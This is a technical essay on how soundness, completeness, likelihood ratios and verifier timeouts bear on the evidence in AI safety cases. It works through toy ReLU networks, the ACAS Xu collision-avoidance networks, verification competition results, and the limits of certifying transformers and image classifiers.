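# What soundness, completeness and their absence buy in an AI safety case

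## Safety cases and the two ways a check can be wrong

A safety case is an organised argument that uses evidence to show that a system is safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The UK Ministry of Defence gives nearly the same definition in its standard Def Stan 00-056 and repeats it in its online guidance, ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024). The practice formally began in Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. Carmakers and healthcare organisations have since adopted it, and AI developers such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include it in their safety frameworks, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan recount in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026).

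Much of the evidence in a safety case comes from checks, such as test campaigns, mathematical proofs or statistical estimates. A check is wrong if it passes a system that has the fault it tests for, or fails a system that does not have it. How often a check makes each mistake determines how much a pass should raise a decision-maker's confidence and how much a failure should lower it.

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) describes the parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement about the system and its surroundings that is either true or false. Evidence is a record of an observation or experiment. The argument explains why the evidence establishes a claim, and why several small claims together establish a larger one. The result is a tree, with evidence at the leaves and the claim that the system is safe at the top.

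ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, is a small example. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes a neural network that receives five measurements of an aircraft and an intruder (distance, angles and speeds) and outputs one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The engineers who designed the software wrote down nine properties the network should have. Under Property 3, the network must not advise "clear of conflict" if the intruder is directly ahead and approaching.

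Suppose an operator wants to install this network in a drone. The top claim of the safety case is that the drone can fly safely in its intended airspace. A supporting claim is that the network satisfies Property 3, and the evidence for it might be the output of a program that checked the network. The safety case must then give reasons to believe that the output is correct, that Property 3 covers the dangerous encounters, and that the file the engineers checked is the one installed on the drone. A gap in any of these reasons undermines the case, even if nobody has seen the network misbehave.

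### Specifications and verdicts

Property 3 has to become precise before any program can check it. A specification is a precise property together with the inputs over which it must hold. For a neural network $f$, Cordeiro and colleagues write it as a condition $P$ on the input and a condition $Q$ on the output:

$$\forall x:\; P(x) \Rightarrow Q(f(x))$$

For Property 3, $P$ is a set of ranges for the five measurements that together mean "ahead and approaching", and $Q$ rules out one of the five advisories. A counterexample is an input that satisfies $P$ but whose output violates $Q$.

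A verifier is a program that takes a system and a specification and returns one of three verdicts: "proved", "violated" or "unknown". A toy network from Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, is small enough to show all three by hand. It has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between −2 and 2, and its output is

$$y = -\max(x_1+x_2,\,0) - \max(-x_1-x_2,\,0)$$

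This equals $-|x_1+x_2|$, so the output never falls below −4. The property $y > -5$ is therefore true, and a verifier that computes the exact minimum returns "proved". The property $y > -3$ is false because the input $x_1 = x_2 = 2$ gives −4, and a verifier that finds this input can return "violated" and show it.

"Unknown" arises when the verifier uses an approximation. Each of the two $\max$ terms lies between 0 and 4, so a program that tracks only those ranges computes a range of −8 to 0 for $y$. This is an over-approximation because it contains every output the network can produce, plus some it cannot, since the two terms are never both 4. The range extends below −5, so the program cannot prove $y > -5$, even though the property is true.

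Some tools print "violated" at this point rather than "unknown". Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019) warn in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* that a solver that compares an over-approximation with the permitted outputs may return "violated" for a property that holds. So a "violated" verdict without a specific counterexample should carry no more weight than an "unknown".

### Soundness and completeness

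Two implications connect the verdict "proved" with the truth, and they run in opposite directions. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, define them in the way that matters most for safety:

- A method is sound if "proved" implies true: it returns "proved" only when the property holds.
- A method is complete if true implies "proved": it returns "proved" whenever the property holds.

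Soundness and completeness are each trivial to achieve alone. Without examining the system, a program can be sound by never printing "proved" or complete by always printing it.

*Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Meng, Bai et al., 2022) classifies possible errors as in a hypothesis test, by comparing the decision with the facts. The scheme has only two decisions, but a check can also return a third verdict, "unknown". For someone deciding whether to deploy, "unknown" belongs with "violated", because neither is a pass.

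| | The property is true | The property is false |
|---|---|---|
| **Pass** ("proved") | Correct pass | **Missed violation** (soundness rules this out) |
| **No pass** ("violated" or "unknown") | **False alarm** (completeness rules this out) | Caught violation if the verdict is "violated"; if it is "unknown", no pass but no diagnosis either |

The "unknown" on $y > -5$ is a false alarm in this sense because a good system failed to pass, even though the program's output wasn't false. An "unknown" on a false property correctly stops the system from passing, but it doesn't show the engineers what to repair.

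A verifier that is sound and, given enough time, complete is called exact. One that is sound but fails to prove some true properties is called incomplete. Safety engineers usually give up completeness first. In *Avionic Software Verification by Abstract Interpretation*, Cousot (2007) tells an audience of avionics specialists that soundness is always required. The avionics standard DO-333 accepts a formal analysis as certification evidence only if it is sound.

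In ordinary testing, by contrast, a team searches for counterexamples, by random sampling or with a clever attack, and passes any system it fails to break. Szász and colleagues point out that this procedure is complete. If the property is true, there are no counterexamples to find, so the system always passes. (This holds for the deployed system only if the search runs on the deployed implementation.) The procedure is not sound, because the search can miss a counterexample.

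The toy network shows how easily that happens. The false property $y > -3$ fails only in two corners of the input square, which together cover one sixteenth of its area. A test on ten inputs drawn uniformly at random misses both corners, and so passes the false property, with probability $(15/16)^{10}$, or about 52%. The same test always passes the true property $y > -5$, which the range-tracking program fails to pass. Bunel and colleagues state that verification has to prove that no counterexample can exist, and that failing to find one is not enough.

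### Conflicting uses of the words

Anyone who reads the evidence in a safety case will meet these terms with other meanings, and sometimes with the two meanings swapped.

The swap is common among researchers who build bug finders. *Soundness and its Role in Bug Detection Systems* (Xie, Naik and colleagues) calls a bug finder sound if it detects every possible error of a certain class, which matches the definition above. Patrice Godefroid took the opposite position at the same 2005 workshop. In Reid's summary, *The soundness of bugs is what matters (position statement)*, "sound bugs" are bugs that can actually occur, and false alarms are "unsound" ones. Both usages survived, and Smaragdakis (2016) observes in *From Soundiness to Soundness* that a dynamic analysis, which runs the program, is typically called "sound" if it warns only of true bugs, while a static analysis, which examines the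 code without running it, is called "sound" if it catches all of them.

The confusion arises because "unsound" describes different errors in different tools. In logic, a system is sound if all its conclusions are true. A verifier's main conclusion is that there is no violation, so an unsound verifier misses violations. A bug finder's main conclusion is that there is a bug at a particular place, so an unsound bug finder raises false alarms. Cousot avoids the problem by defining soundness for both answers, so that a "yes" means the property holds and a "no" means it fails. When a vendor calls a tool sound, it is useful to ask which of its outputs the guarantee covers.

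"Complete" can also mean that a verifier always decides. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) calls a verifier complete if it gives a definite answer to any query, given enough time. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) requires a proof or a counterexample in finite time. Liu and colleagues use both meanings in one survey. In their introduction, a complete algorithm confirms every true property, and in their formal definitions it must also never return "unknown". The difference is small for a verifier whose "proved" and "violated" verdicts are both reliable, because if it always decides, it must prove every true property. The difference matters a great deal for an unsound method such as the ten-point test, which always decides but is usually wrong on $y > -3$.

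*SoK* (2020), a survey of certified robustness, calls verification complete if the answer "not verified" guarantees that a counterexample exists. This is worded differently from the definition used here but is equivalent to it, because if every failure to verify means that the property is false, then every true property gets verified. *Sciduction* (2012) uses a definition that looks similar but is not equivalent. It calls a verifier complete if it outputs "NO" whenever the property fails. A program that always prints "NO" meets that definition and is also sound, so a verifier can be sound and complete in this sense and still be useless.

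"False positive" and "false negative" are also ambiguous. Meng and colleagues call a missed violation a false negative. *FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining neural network decisions, reverses the labels because its positive result is a certificate rather than an alarm. Meng and colleagues mix the two conventions, since they also call a caught violation a *true* negative. The terms "missed violation" and "false alarm" avoid this ambiguity.

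### What a pass is worth

Soundness and completeness are all-or-nothing properties, and real checks often fall short of both. A decision-maker then needs a measure of degree. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that evidence has to discriminate between a claim and its negation, and one of the measures they discuss compares how likely the evidence would be in each case. For a pass, that is the likelihood ratio

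$$\frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{property true})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{property false})}$$

The idea goes back to the wartime codebreaking of Alan Turing and I. J. Good, and Good used the logarithm of this ratio as the weight of evidence. By Bayes' rule, a pass multiplies the odds that the property is true by the ratio. Perfect completeness makes the numerator one, and perfect soundness makes the denominator zero. A pass from a perfectly sound method therefore proves that the property is true, whatever anyone believed beforehand.

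A ratio of one means that the pass provides no evidence, however impressive the work behind it. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a test oracle, the procedure that judges whether each test came out right. A team offers as evidence that its oracle did well on the previous version of the system. If the requirements have changed since then, that result is as likely with a faulty oracle as with a good one, so it is no evidence of how the oracle handles the changed requirements.

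Here is a worked comparison. Suppose that engineers put the probability that a property holds at 0.9 before any check, which is odds of 9 to 1. They can use one of two checks:

- A tool that proves 80% of true properties and, because of some defect, also "proves" 1% of false ones. Its ratio is 0.80/0.01 = 80.
- A test that passes every true property and 30% of false ones. Its ratio is 1/0.30, or about 3.3.

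A pass from the tool raises the odds to 720 to 1, a probability of 0.9986. A pass from the test raises them to 30 to 1, or 0.968. It may help to imagine 1,000 systems, of which 900 have the property and 100 do not:

| | Good systems passed | Bad systems passed | Probability true after a pass | Probability true after no pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | 720 of 900 | 1 of 100 | 0.9986 | 0.645 |
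| Test | 900 of 900 | 30 of 100 | 0.968 | 0 |

The two probabilities after a pass look close, but the remaining doubt is about 23 times larger after the test (3.2%) than after the tool (0.14%). *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) gauges the weight of evidence by the change from the prior to the posterior probability. Calculated by subtraction, this change is 0.099 for the tool and 0.068 for the test, which hides most of the difference in remaining doubt. The remaining doubt is the better measure when the prior is already high and the harm from a missed violation is large.

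Almost all of the tool's advantage comes from the denominator, its 1% rate of wrong proofs. Making the tool complete, so that it proves 100% of true properties instead of 80%, would raise the ratio only from 80 to 100. Cutting the rate of wrong proofs to 0.1% would raise the ratio to 800.

When the system does not pass, the test is much more informative than the tool. If the test's counterexamples are real, a single one brings the probability to zero, since no true property has a counterexample. The tool fails to prove the property for 180 of the 900 good systems and 99 of the 100 bad ones, so after a failed proof the property is still more likely true than not, with probability 180/279, or 0.645. (This assumes the failure gives no further information. If the tool also produced a real counterexample, the probability would again be zero.) A failed proof is weaker evidence against the property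 when the tool can prove fewer true properties. For a perfectly sound tool that proved only 5% of them, a failure would lower the probability only from 0.9 to 0.895.

When the tool returns "unknown", a natural response is to run the test as well. Suppose the test finds nothing and the two checks err independently, which is a generous assumption because a network that is hard to analyse may also be hard to attack. The probability then rises from 0.645 to 0.858, which is still lower than before either check. If the test caught 90% of violations instead of 70%, the probability would rise to 0.948. With these figures, an "unknown" followed by a clean test leaves the engineers more confident than when they started only if the test catches more than about 80% of violations.

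None of these rates describes a real tool, and the prior of 0.9 is a judgment. Bloomfield and Rushby advise against numerical assessments in most cases and prefer grades such as low, medium and high, though they find what-if calculations enlightening. The rate at which a check passes systems that violate the property matters most for a pass, and it is usually the hardest input to estimate. Measuring it requires systems with known violations, and these may be easier to catch than unknown ones.

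## Exact verifiers and the limits of their scale

Exact verifiers, which are both sound and complete, exist for neural networks because many networks consist of very simple parts. Each unit in such a network adds up its weighted inputs and passes the sum through a ReLU (rectified linear unit). If the sum is positive, the ReLU is active and outputs it unchanged. Otherwise, the ReLU is inactive and outputs zero. A ReLU is linear in either state, so if every ReLU stays in one state, the whole network is linear too. Finding the network's lowest output over a range of inputs is then a linear program, which computers can solve quickly.

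### How exact verification works

Take a network with one input and two ReLUs:

$$y = 1.5 - \text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(-x), \qquad -1 \le x \le 1$$

The property to prove is $y > 0$. Each ReLU outputs a value between 0 and 1, so range tracking puts $y$ between −0.5 and 1.5 and returns "unknown", as it did for the toy network in the previous section.

Case splitting settles the question. The ReLUs change state at $x = 0$, so the verifier treats each side separately:

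- If $x \ge 0$, the first ReLU is active and the second outputs zero. Then $y = 1.5 - x$, which is lowest at $x = 1$, where it is 0.5.
- If $x \le 0$, the roles reverse. Then $y = 1.5 + x$, which is lowest at $x = -1$, where it is also 0.5.

These cases cover every permitted input, so $y$ is never below 0.5, which proves the property. The same calculation would refute a false property such as $y > 0.6$, which fails at $x = 1$.

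Mixed-integer programming puts the two states into the constraints. Suppose a ReLU has input $h$, which lies between a negative number $l$ and a positive number $u$, and output $z$. The 2017 paper *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* adds a switch $a$ that can only be 0 or 1:

$$z \ge 0, \qquad z \ge h, \qquad z \le u\,a, \qquad z \le h - l\,(1-a)$$

Setting $a = 1$ forces $z = h$, the active state, and setting $a = 0$ forces $z = 0$. A general-purpose solver then minimises $y$ over all inputs and all settings of the switches. It usually starts by allowing fractional values of $a$, which gives an easier problem whose minimum is never higher than the true one. For the toy network, this minimum is 0.5, so the solver can stop. When the easier problem is not enough, the solver fixes one switch at 0 and then at 1, and solves both versions.

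Branch and bound is the general form of this procedure:

1. Compute a lower bound on $y$ over the current region with a fast approximation.
2. If the bound is above zero, this region needs no more work.
3. If not, search the region for a counterexample, and stop if one turns up.
4. If none turns up, split the region in two and repeat.

On the toy network, the range-tracking bound is −0.5 for the whole interval but 0.5 for each half, so one split is enough. A verifier can split either the range of an input or the state of a ReLU. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool, PyRAT, that splits inputs on small problems and ReLU states on larger networks. Splitting on ReLU states must eventually end, because a network has finitely many of them and fixing them all leaves a linear program, so PyRAT's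 developers call it complete for ReLU networks "given enough time".

### Why the worst case is exponential

A network with $n$ ReLUs has up to $2^n$ combinations of ReLU states. For 300 ReLUs that is about $2 \times 10^{90}$, far too many to examine one by one. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that violates a property is NP-complete, so no algorithm is likely to remove this difficulty in general. Solutions to an NP-complete problem are easy to check, but nobody knows an algorithm that always finds them quickly, and a fast algorithm for one such problem would give fast algorithms for all of them.

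Their proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle is a list of clauses, each of which requires at least one of three statements to be true, and the task is to find truth values that satisfy every clause. Write 1 for true and 0 for false. A single ReLU can then evaluate a clause whose statements have the values $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$:

$$1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3)$$

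For each clause of a 3-SAT puzzle, the network computes a value that is 0 if all three statements are false and 1 if at least one is true. It adds up these values, so with $n$ clauses its output reaches $n$ only if all of them hold. (Some extra ReLUs keep the inputs close to 0 or 1.) If a verifier tries to prove that the output never reaches $n$, any counterexample it finds is a solution to the puzzle, so a verifier that was fast on every network would also be fast on every 3-SAT puzzle.

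This result concerns the hardest networks, and many others are much easier to verify. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester used the same construction to turn 100 random puzzles, with up to 100 variables each, into test problems for verifiers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that four tools solved all 100 correctly.

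Verifiers get these results by avoiding most of the splits. Reluplex, built by Katz and colleagues, extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. It treats each ReLU's input and output as separate variables whose values may temporarily violate the ReLU function. It repairs these violations one at a time and splits on a ReLU only after repairing it five times. It also narrows the range of values each unit can take, and a ReLU whose input can no longer change sign needs no split. Splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs often made it unnecessary to split on the rest.

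In *When to Trust AI*, Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023) call a ReLU "unstable" if it can be in either state within the region under study. A smaller region usually contains fewer unstable ReLUs, so narrow properties tend to be much faster to prove. In one of the tests by Katz and colleagues, proving that a network's decision stayed the same took 6 seconds when each input could change by up to 0.01, and about four hours when each input could change by up to 0.1.

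### What happens at the time limit

Completeness guarantees an answer only if the exact verifier has unlimited time. In practice it runs under a time limit, and if it has not finished by then, the result is "unknown", as it can be with an incomplete verifier. A safety case should therefore state the time limit and how many queries reached it.

Timeouts can change which of two networks looks better. Ladner and colleagues report tests of six image classifiers trained to be easy to verify. The verifier had 1,000 seconds per image to determine whether small changes to the pixels could change a classifier's answer. Across 10,000 test images for each classifier, 2,994 of the 60,000 queries (5%) timed out. One network had a certified accuracy of 66.0%, meaning that it classified that share of the images correctly and the verifier proved those answers robust. A wider version of the network had 60.3%.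 But 14.3% of the wider network's queries timed out, compared with 6.6% of the other's. If both networks were robust in all the queries that timed out, the wider one would lead by 74.6% to 72.6%.

Many verifiers try a quick attack on the network before the long search, so a timeout often means that the attack failed. Whether such a timeout should raise or lower confidence in the property depends on how many violations the attack would normally catch, as in the worked example of the previous section.

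### The ACAS Xu networks

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on a prototype of ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system's developers had a lookup table that mapped sensor measurements to advisories, but it needed over 2 gigabytes of memory, a concern for certified avionics hardware. An array of 45 neural networks could replace the table and needed less than 3 megabytes. Each network has five inputs and 300 ReLUs, and covers one combination of the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

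Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, which cannot rule out faults between the tested points. Katz and colleagues therefore checked ten properties, most of them on only some of the networks:

| Property | Networks checked | Result | Total time, excluding timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold (low scores are better) | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 hours |
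| 2. In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst-rated advisory | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated | 23 hours |
| 3 and 4. If the intruder is directly ahead, the advisory is never "clear of conflict" | 42 for each property | All proved | 11 hours |
| 5 to 10. The advisories are consistent in specific regions | 1 for each property | 4 proved, 1 violated, 1 timed out | 100 hours |

Reluplex proved 130 of the 171 queries, found violations in 36 and timed out on five. Property 6 alone took 50 hours and 548,496 splits, a tiny fraction of the $2^{300}$ possible combinations.

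General-purpose solvers did much worse than Reluplex on eight simpler queries with a four-hour limit. Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on any of them. Of the four logic-based solvers tested, two solved none and the other two solved two each. Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, solved three almost immediately but timed out whenever it had to split cases.

The same networks are still a standard test. The 2026 competition checked properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 instances. Ladner and colleagues note that the original runs took from seconds to days, and that some never finished. Three tools answered all 186 instances within the competition's limit of 116 seconds each, proving the property in 139 and finding violations in 47. The five queries that timed out in 2017 now have answers, so those timeouts were due to the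 tools of the time. PyRAT needed less than three seconds for each of the first 46 instances on the list. Better algorithms and faster hardware, including graphics processors, both contributed to the speedup.

The competition also gives a rough measure of how much completeness helps on small networks. One entrant, SuperSimple, is a deliberately basic tool that attacks the network and then tries a fast incomplete proof, with no case splitting. It proved 54 of the 186 instances, found 38 violated and left 94 unanswered, while the leading exact tools answered all 186.

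### Checking a counterexample and trusting a proof

An exact verifier reports either that a property holds or that a counterexample violates it, and the first answer requires more trust in the verifier. An engineer can check a counterexample by running the network once on that input. If the output violates the property, the counterexample is real even if the verifier has bugs.

For property 8, the counterexample was an input on which the network disagreed with the lookup table. The developers had seen the same discrepancy in simulations and planned to retrain the network. The 35 violations of property 2 were also real, but Katz and colleagues report that they were acceptable. The networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory, so they may rate "clear of conflict" worst even when the intruder is far away. A confirmed counterexample shows that the system violates the specification,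 but someone still has to decide whether to change the system or the specification.

No number of runs can confirm a "proved" verdict, so the reader has to trust the whole computation, which for Reluplex can involve millions of steps in rounded arithmetic. Katz and colleagues measured the accumulated rounding error every 5,000 steps and restored the equations from the originals if it exceeded one millionth. They acknowledge that this increases confidence but does not guarantee soundness. The alternative to trusting the computation is a verifier that also outputs a proof for a separate program to check, which is a long-term goal of the competition's organisers.

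Even a counterexample can be ambiguous when the output is very close to the limit, because different software rounds differently. In earlier competitions the organisers accepted counterexamples that met the specification only within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could report a violation, and both could count as correct. For 2026 they required the input to satisfy the specification exactly, and ran every submitted input through one fixed version of the software. A counterexample whose output violated the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001 no longer counted against another tool's proof.

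How a verifier was built matters for trusting its proofs, but not its counterexamples. Vibecheck, the verifier that came second in 2026, is one that its developers built in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool. Anyone can run the networks to confirm the 1,161 violations it found. Its 1,947 proofs depend on largely AI-written code being correct, although agreement with independently built tools is some evidence for them.

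### How far exact verification scales

The main track of the 2026 competition had 3,373 instances on 467 networks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines branch and bound with fast bounds computed on graphics processors, and it uses mixed-integer programming on some smaller networks. Ladner and colleagues report that it proved 1,982 properties and found 1,182 violated. Together these make up 94% of the instances, leaving 209 unresolved.

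This percentage should not be read as a success rate for neural networks in general. Nearly a third of the instances came from one set of small text classifiers, and without them the rate falls to 91%. The participants also voted on which benchmarks to include, and some proposers removed instances that were too easy. A selection of the winner's results gives a better picture:

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Instances | Proved | Violated | Unsolved |
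|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

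Every instance on VGG-16, the largest network, was solved, while the much smaller vision transformers account for more than a third of all unsolved instances. Difficulty therefore depends at least as much on the width of the property and the kind of operations in the network as on the network's size.

The VGG-16 properties are narrow. Each states that limited changes to the pixels of one photograph do not alter the network's classification. Some of the 18 properties allow a change to a single pixel, and others allow changes to all 150,528 input values. A proof shows only that the classification stays the same under the allowed changes to that photograph, so it would hold just as well if the network had misclassified the original. Some of the ACAS Xu properties are broader and cover whole classes of encounters, but the networks have about one ten-thousandth as many parameters.

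### Transformers and language models

The language model GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, over 1,200 times as many as VGG-16. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the main formal methods so far work only on small networks. It also suggests that progress in scaling approximate methods will make it feasible to verify individual properties of models with billions of parameters.

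Language models pose another difficulty that more computing power would not remove. They are transformers, which use attention to determine how much each token (a word or part of a word) draws on the others. Attention multiplies pairs of quantities that both depend on the input, then applies a curved function called softmax. Unlike ReLUs, these operations cannot be split into a finite number of linear cases. A verifier can keep splitting the region and tightening its approximation, but it never reduces the problem to a finite set of linear programs that settles it.

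The vision transformers in the competition had only two or three layers, and the properties allowed each pixel to change by 1/255 of its range. Even so, the winner failed to prove 77 of 200 properties within 100 seconds each. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200. The proposers had removed nearly all instances with known counterexamples, so a wrong proof would be hard to catch on this benchmark.

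An attention head compares a query from one token with keys from the others. Ataei (2026) proved in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* that finding a head's exact worst case is NP-hard when the query varies and each token can move within a box, even with two tokens. The difficulty comes from multiplying the query and key, not from the softmax, which many researchers regard as the obstacle.

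The same work shows that an algorithm can efficiently compute the exact worst case if the query is fixed. It can also do so for any query if the possible changes are a given list of token substitutions, which is closer to how people attack language models. Ataei tested the theory on the heads of GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 heads. But each result limits only the output of one head in isolation, which doesn't limit what the model writes.

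Most work on verifying whole transformers uses inexact methods. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) describes the field as "at a very early stage" and uses over-approximation on ten models that classify the sentiment of a text, including TinyBERT, a small language model. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) instead relates transformers to simpler models of computation that theorists already understand well.

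For now, it is more practical to verify small networks that work alongside a language model, such as the safeNLP networks in the table. One recognises when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, and another recognises medical queries. A language model first converts each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, which a network with 128 ReLUs then classifies. The benchmark's designers reworded each sentence in several ways and drew the smallest box around the resulting points. The verifier had to prove that the network classifies every point in the box correctly. Ladner and colleagues suggest that such verified networks could screen the inputs to larger systems.

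The winner proved this for 418 boxes and found counterexamples in 662. A point in a box may not correspond to any real sentence, so a counterexample might never occur in use. A new rewording could also fall outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply. A larger verifier would not fix either problem, because both come from describing "sentences with the same meaning" as a box of numbers. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* notes that researchers do not yet have an adequate mathematical description of tokens and changes in meaning.

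## Incomplete verifiers and the false alarms of robustness certification

An incomplete verifier avoids the long search of an exact verifier by computing an over-approximation of the network's outputs. Its proofs are sound, but it returns "unknown" for some true properties. These false alarms become rarer as the over-approximation fits the true outputs more closely.

### Interval bounds and linear bounds

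The toy network from the previous section, $y = 1.5 - \text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(-x)$ for $x$ between −1 and 1, shows how much the fit matters. The property to prove is again $y > 0$, which holds because the true minimum is 0.5.

Range tracking, which researchers call interval bounds, gave a lower bound of −0.5 and so failed to prove the property. It records only the lowest and highest value of each unit, so it allows both ReLUs to output 1 at the same time, even though that would require $x$ to be both 1 and −1.

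Linear bounds also record how each unit depends on its input. In the version that Kwiatkowska and Zhang describe, a ReLU whose input $h$ lies between a negative number $l$ and a positive number $u$ satisfies

$$\alpha h \;\le\; \text{ReLU}(h) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(h-l)}{u-l}$$

where $\alpha$ can be any number from 0 to 1. The upper bound is the straight line that joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. For the toy network, it gives

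$$\text{ReLU}(x) \le \frac{x+1}{2}, \qquad \text{ReLU}(-x) \le \frac{1-x}{2}$$

When the verifier adds these two bounds, $x$ cancels and leaves 1, so the two ReLUs sum to at most 1. Therefore $y$ is at least 0.5, which proves the property without case splitting.

Both methods are sound, and they differ only in precision and the amount of computation they need. In a deep network, a verifier that uses linear bounds expresses each unit in terms of the layer before it, substitutes that layer's bounds, and continues back towards the input. *ConstraintFlow* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the most computationally intensive step of DeepPoly, a popular verifier of this type. Stopping the substitution early and using intervals from there on is faster but less precise.

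Interval bounds lose precision even in layers without ReLUs. Suppose that one layer computes $a = x_1 + x_2$ and $b = x_1 - x_2$, with both inputs between −1 and 1, and the next layer computes $a + b$ and $a - b$. The first result is $2x_1$, which lies between −2 and 2. Interval bounds put $a$ and $b$ each between −2 and 2, and so put their sum between −4 and 4, which is twice as wide as the true range. Each further pair of such layers doubles this ratio, so after ten pairs the computed range is 1,024 times as wide as the true one, while linear bounds remain exact.

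### How tight a relaxation can be

Linear bounds are a type of convex relaxation. A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points, and finding the minimum over such a set is usually easy. But convexity forces the verifier to include points that the network can't reach, which limits how tight the bounds can be.

For an example, take a network with two units that both compute $\text{ReLU}(x)$, again for $x$ between −1 and 1:

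$$y = 0.25 + \text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(x)$$

The output is always 0.25, so $y > 0$ is true. Suppose the verifier relaxes each unit separately. A ReLU outputs 0 at $x = -1$ and 1 at $x = 1$, so any convex relaxation of it must include the midpoint, an output of 0.5 at $x = 0$, as well as the real output there, which is 0. The verifier must therefore allow the first unit to output 0 while the second outputs 0.5, which makes $y$ equal to −0.25. No method that relaxes the units separately can prove $y > 0$, however long it runs.

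A poor choice of slope makes the bound even worse. The linear bound on this network is −0.75 with $\alpha = 0$, no better than the interval bound, but reaches the limit of −0.25 with $\alpha = 0.5$. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 verification competition, tunes its bounds by gradient ascent, as Ladner and colleagues describe.

A verifier can get past this limit in two ways. It can relax several units together, for instance by adding the constraint that the two outputs here are equal, which gives the exact answer of 0.25. It can also split the range at $x = 0$, which leaves both units linear on each side. α,β-CROWN uses both extra constraints and splitting. A convex relaxation that described all the units jointly and exactly would give the true minimum for every ReLU network, but computing that minimum would be as hard as exact verification. So unless P = NP, any relaxation that always runs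 in polynomial time must be loose on some networks.

### What a robustness certificate covers

Researchers use these bounds mostly for robustness certification, which means proving that every input within a stated distance of a test image keeps the correct label. For an image $x_0$ with correct label $y_0$ and a maximum change $\varepsilon$, the specification is

$$\forall x':\; \lVert x' - x_0 \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; \text{label}(f(x')) = y_0$$

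The condition on the left says that no single pixel value changes by more than $\varepsilon$. CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small photographs in ten classes, stores each image as 3,072 numbers with 256 possible levels each. With $\varepsilon = 2/255$, each number can move up or down by at most two levels. This allows up to $5^{3072}$ different images, a number with more than 2,000 digits, so a test could try only a negligible share of them. A verifier instead computes a lower bound on how far the correct class's score exceeds that of each other class. If all these bounds are positive, the image has a certificate.

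Papers in this field report up to three percentages for a network:

- Ordinary accuracy, also called clean, natural or standard accuracy, is the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly.
- Accuracy under attack is the share that it still classifies correctly after a program has searched for a harmful change.
- Certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and that a verifier has proved robust.

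True robust accuracy is the share of images for which no permitted change produces a wrong label. Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on it, because an attack can miss a harmful change. Certified accuracy is a lower bound, because a sound verifier can fail to certify a robust image but never certifies one that isn't robust.

Suppose that a team checks 1,000 test images. The network classifies 900 correctly, 700 survive the attack and the verifier certifies 620:

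| Outcome | Images | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label without any change | 100 | Not robust |
| Correct label, but the attack succeeds | 200 | Not robust, with a counterexample for each |
| Survives the attack, but no proof | 80 | Undecided |
| Certified | 620 | Robust |

The true robust accuracy on these images is between 62% and 70%, because the evidence doesn't show whether the 80 undecided images are robust. If all 80 are, the verifier has raised false alarms on 11% of the robust images (80 of 700), and if none are, it has raised no false alarms.

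The size of a failed bound doesn't show whether a network is unsafe either. Interval bounds give −0.5 both for the toy network, which is safe, and for the network $y = 0.5 - \text{ReLU}(x)$, which actually outputs −0.5 at $x = 1$.

The verification competition's rules treat "unknown" as no answer. Ladner and colleagues report that a correct verdict earns 10 points, an "unknown" earns nothing and a wrong verdict loses 150. A tool that guesses therefore gains points only if it is right more than 93.75% of the time.

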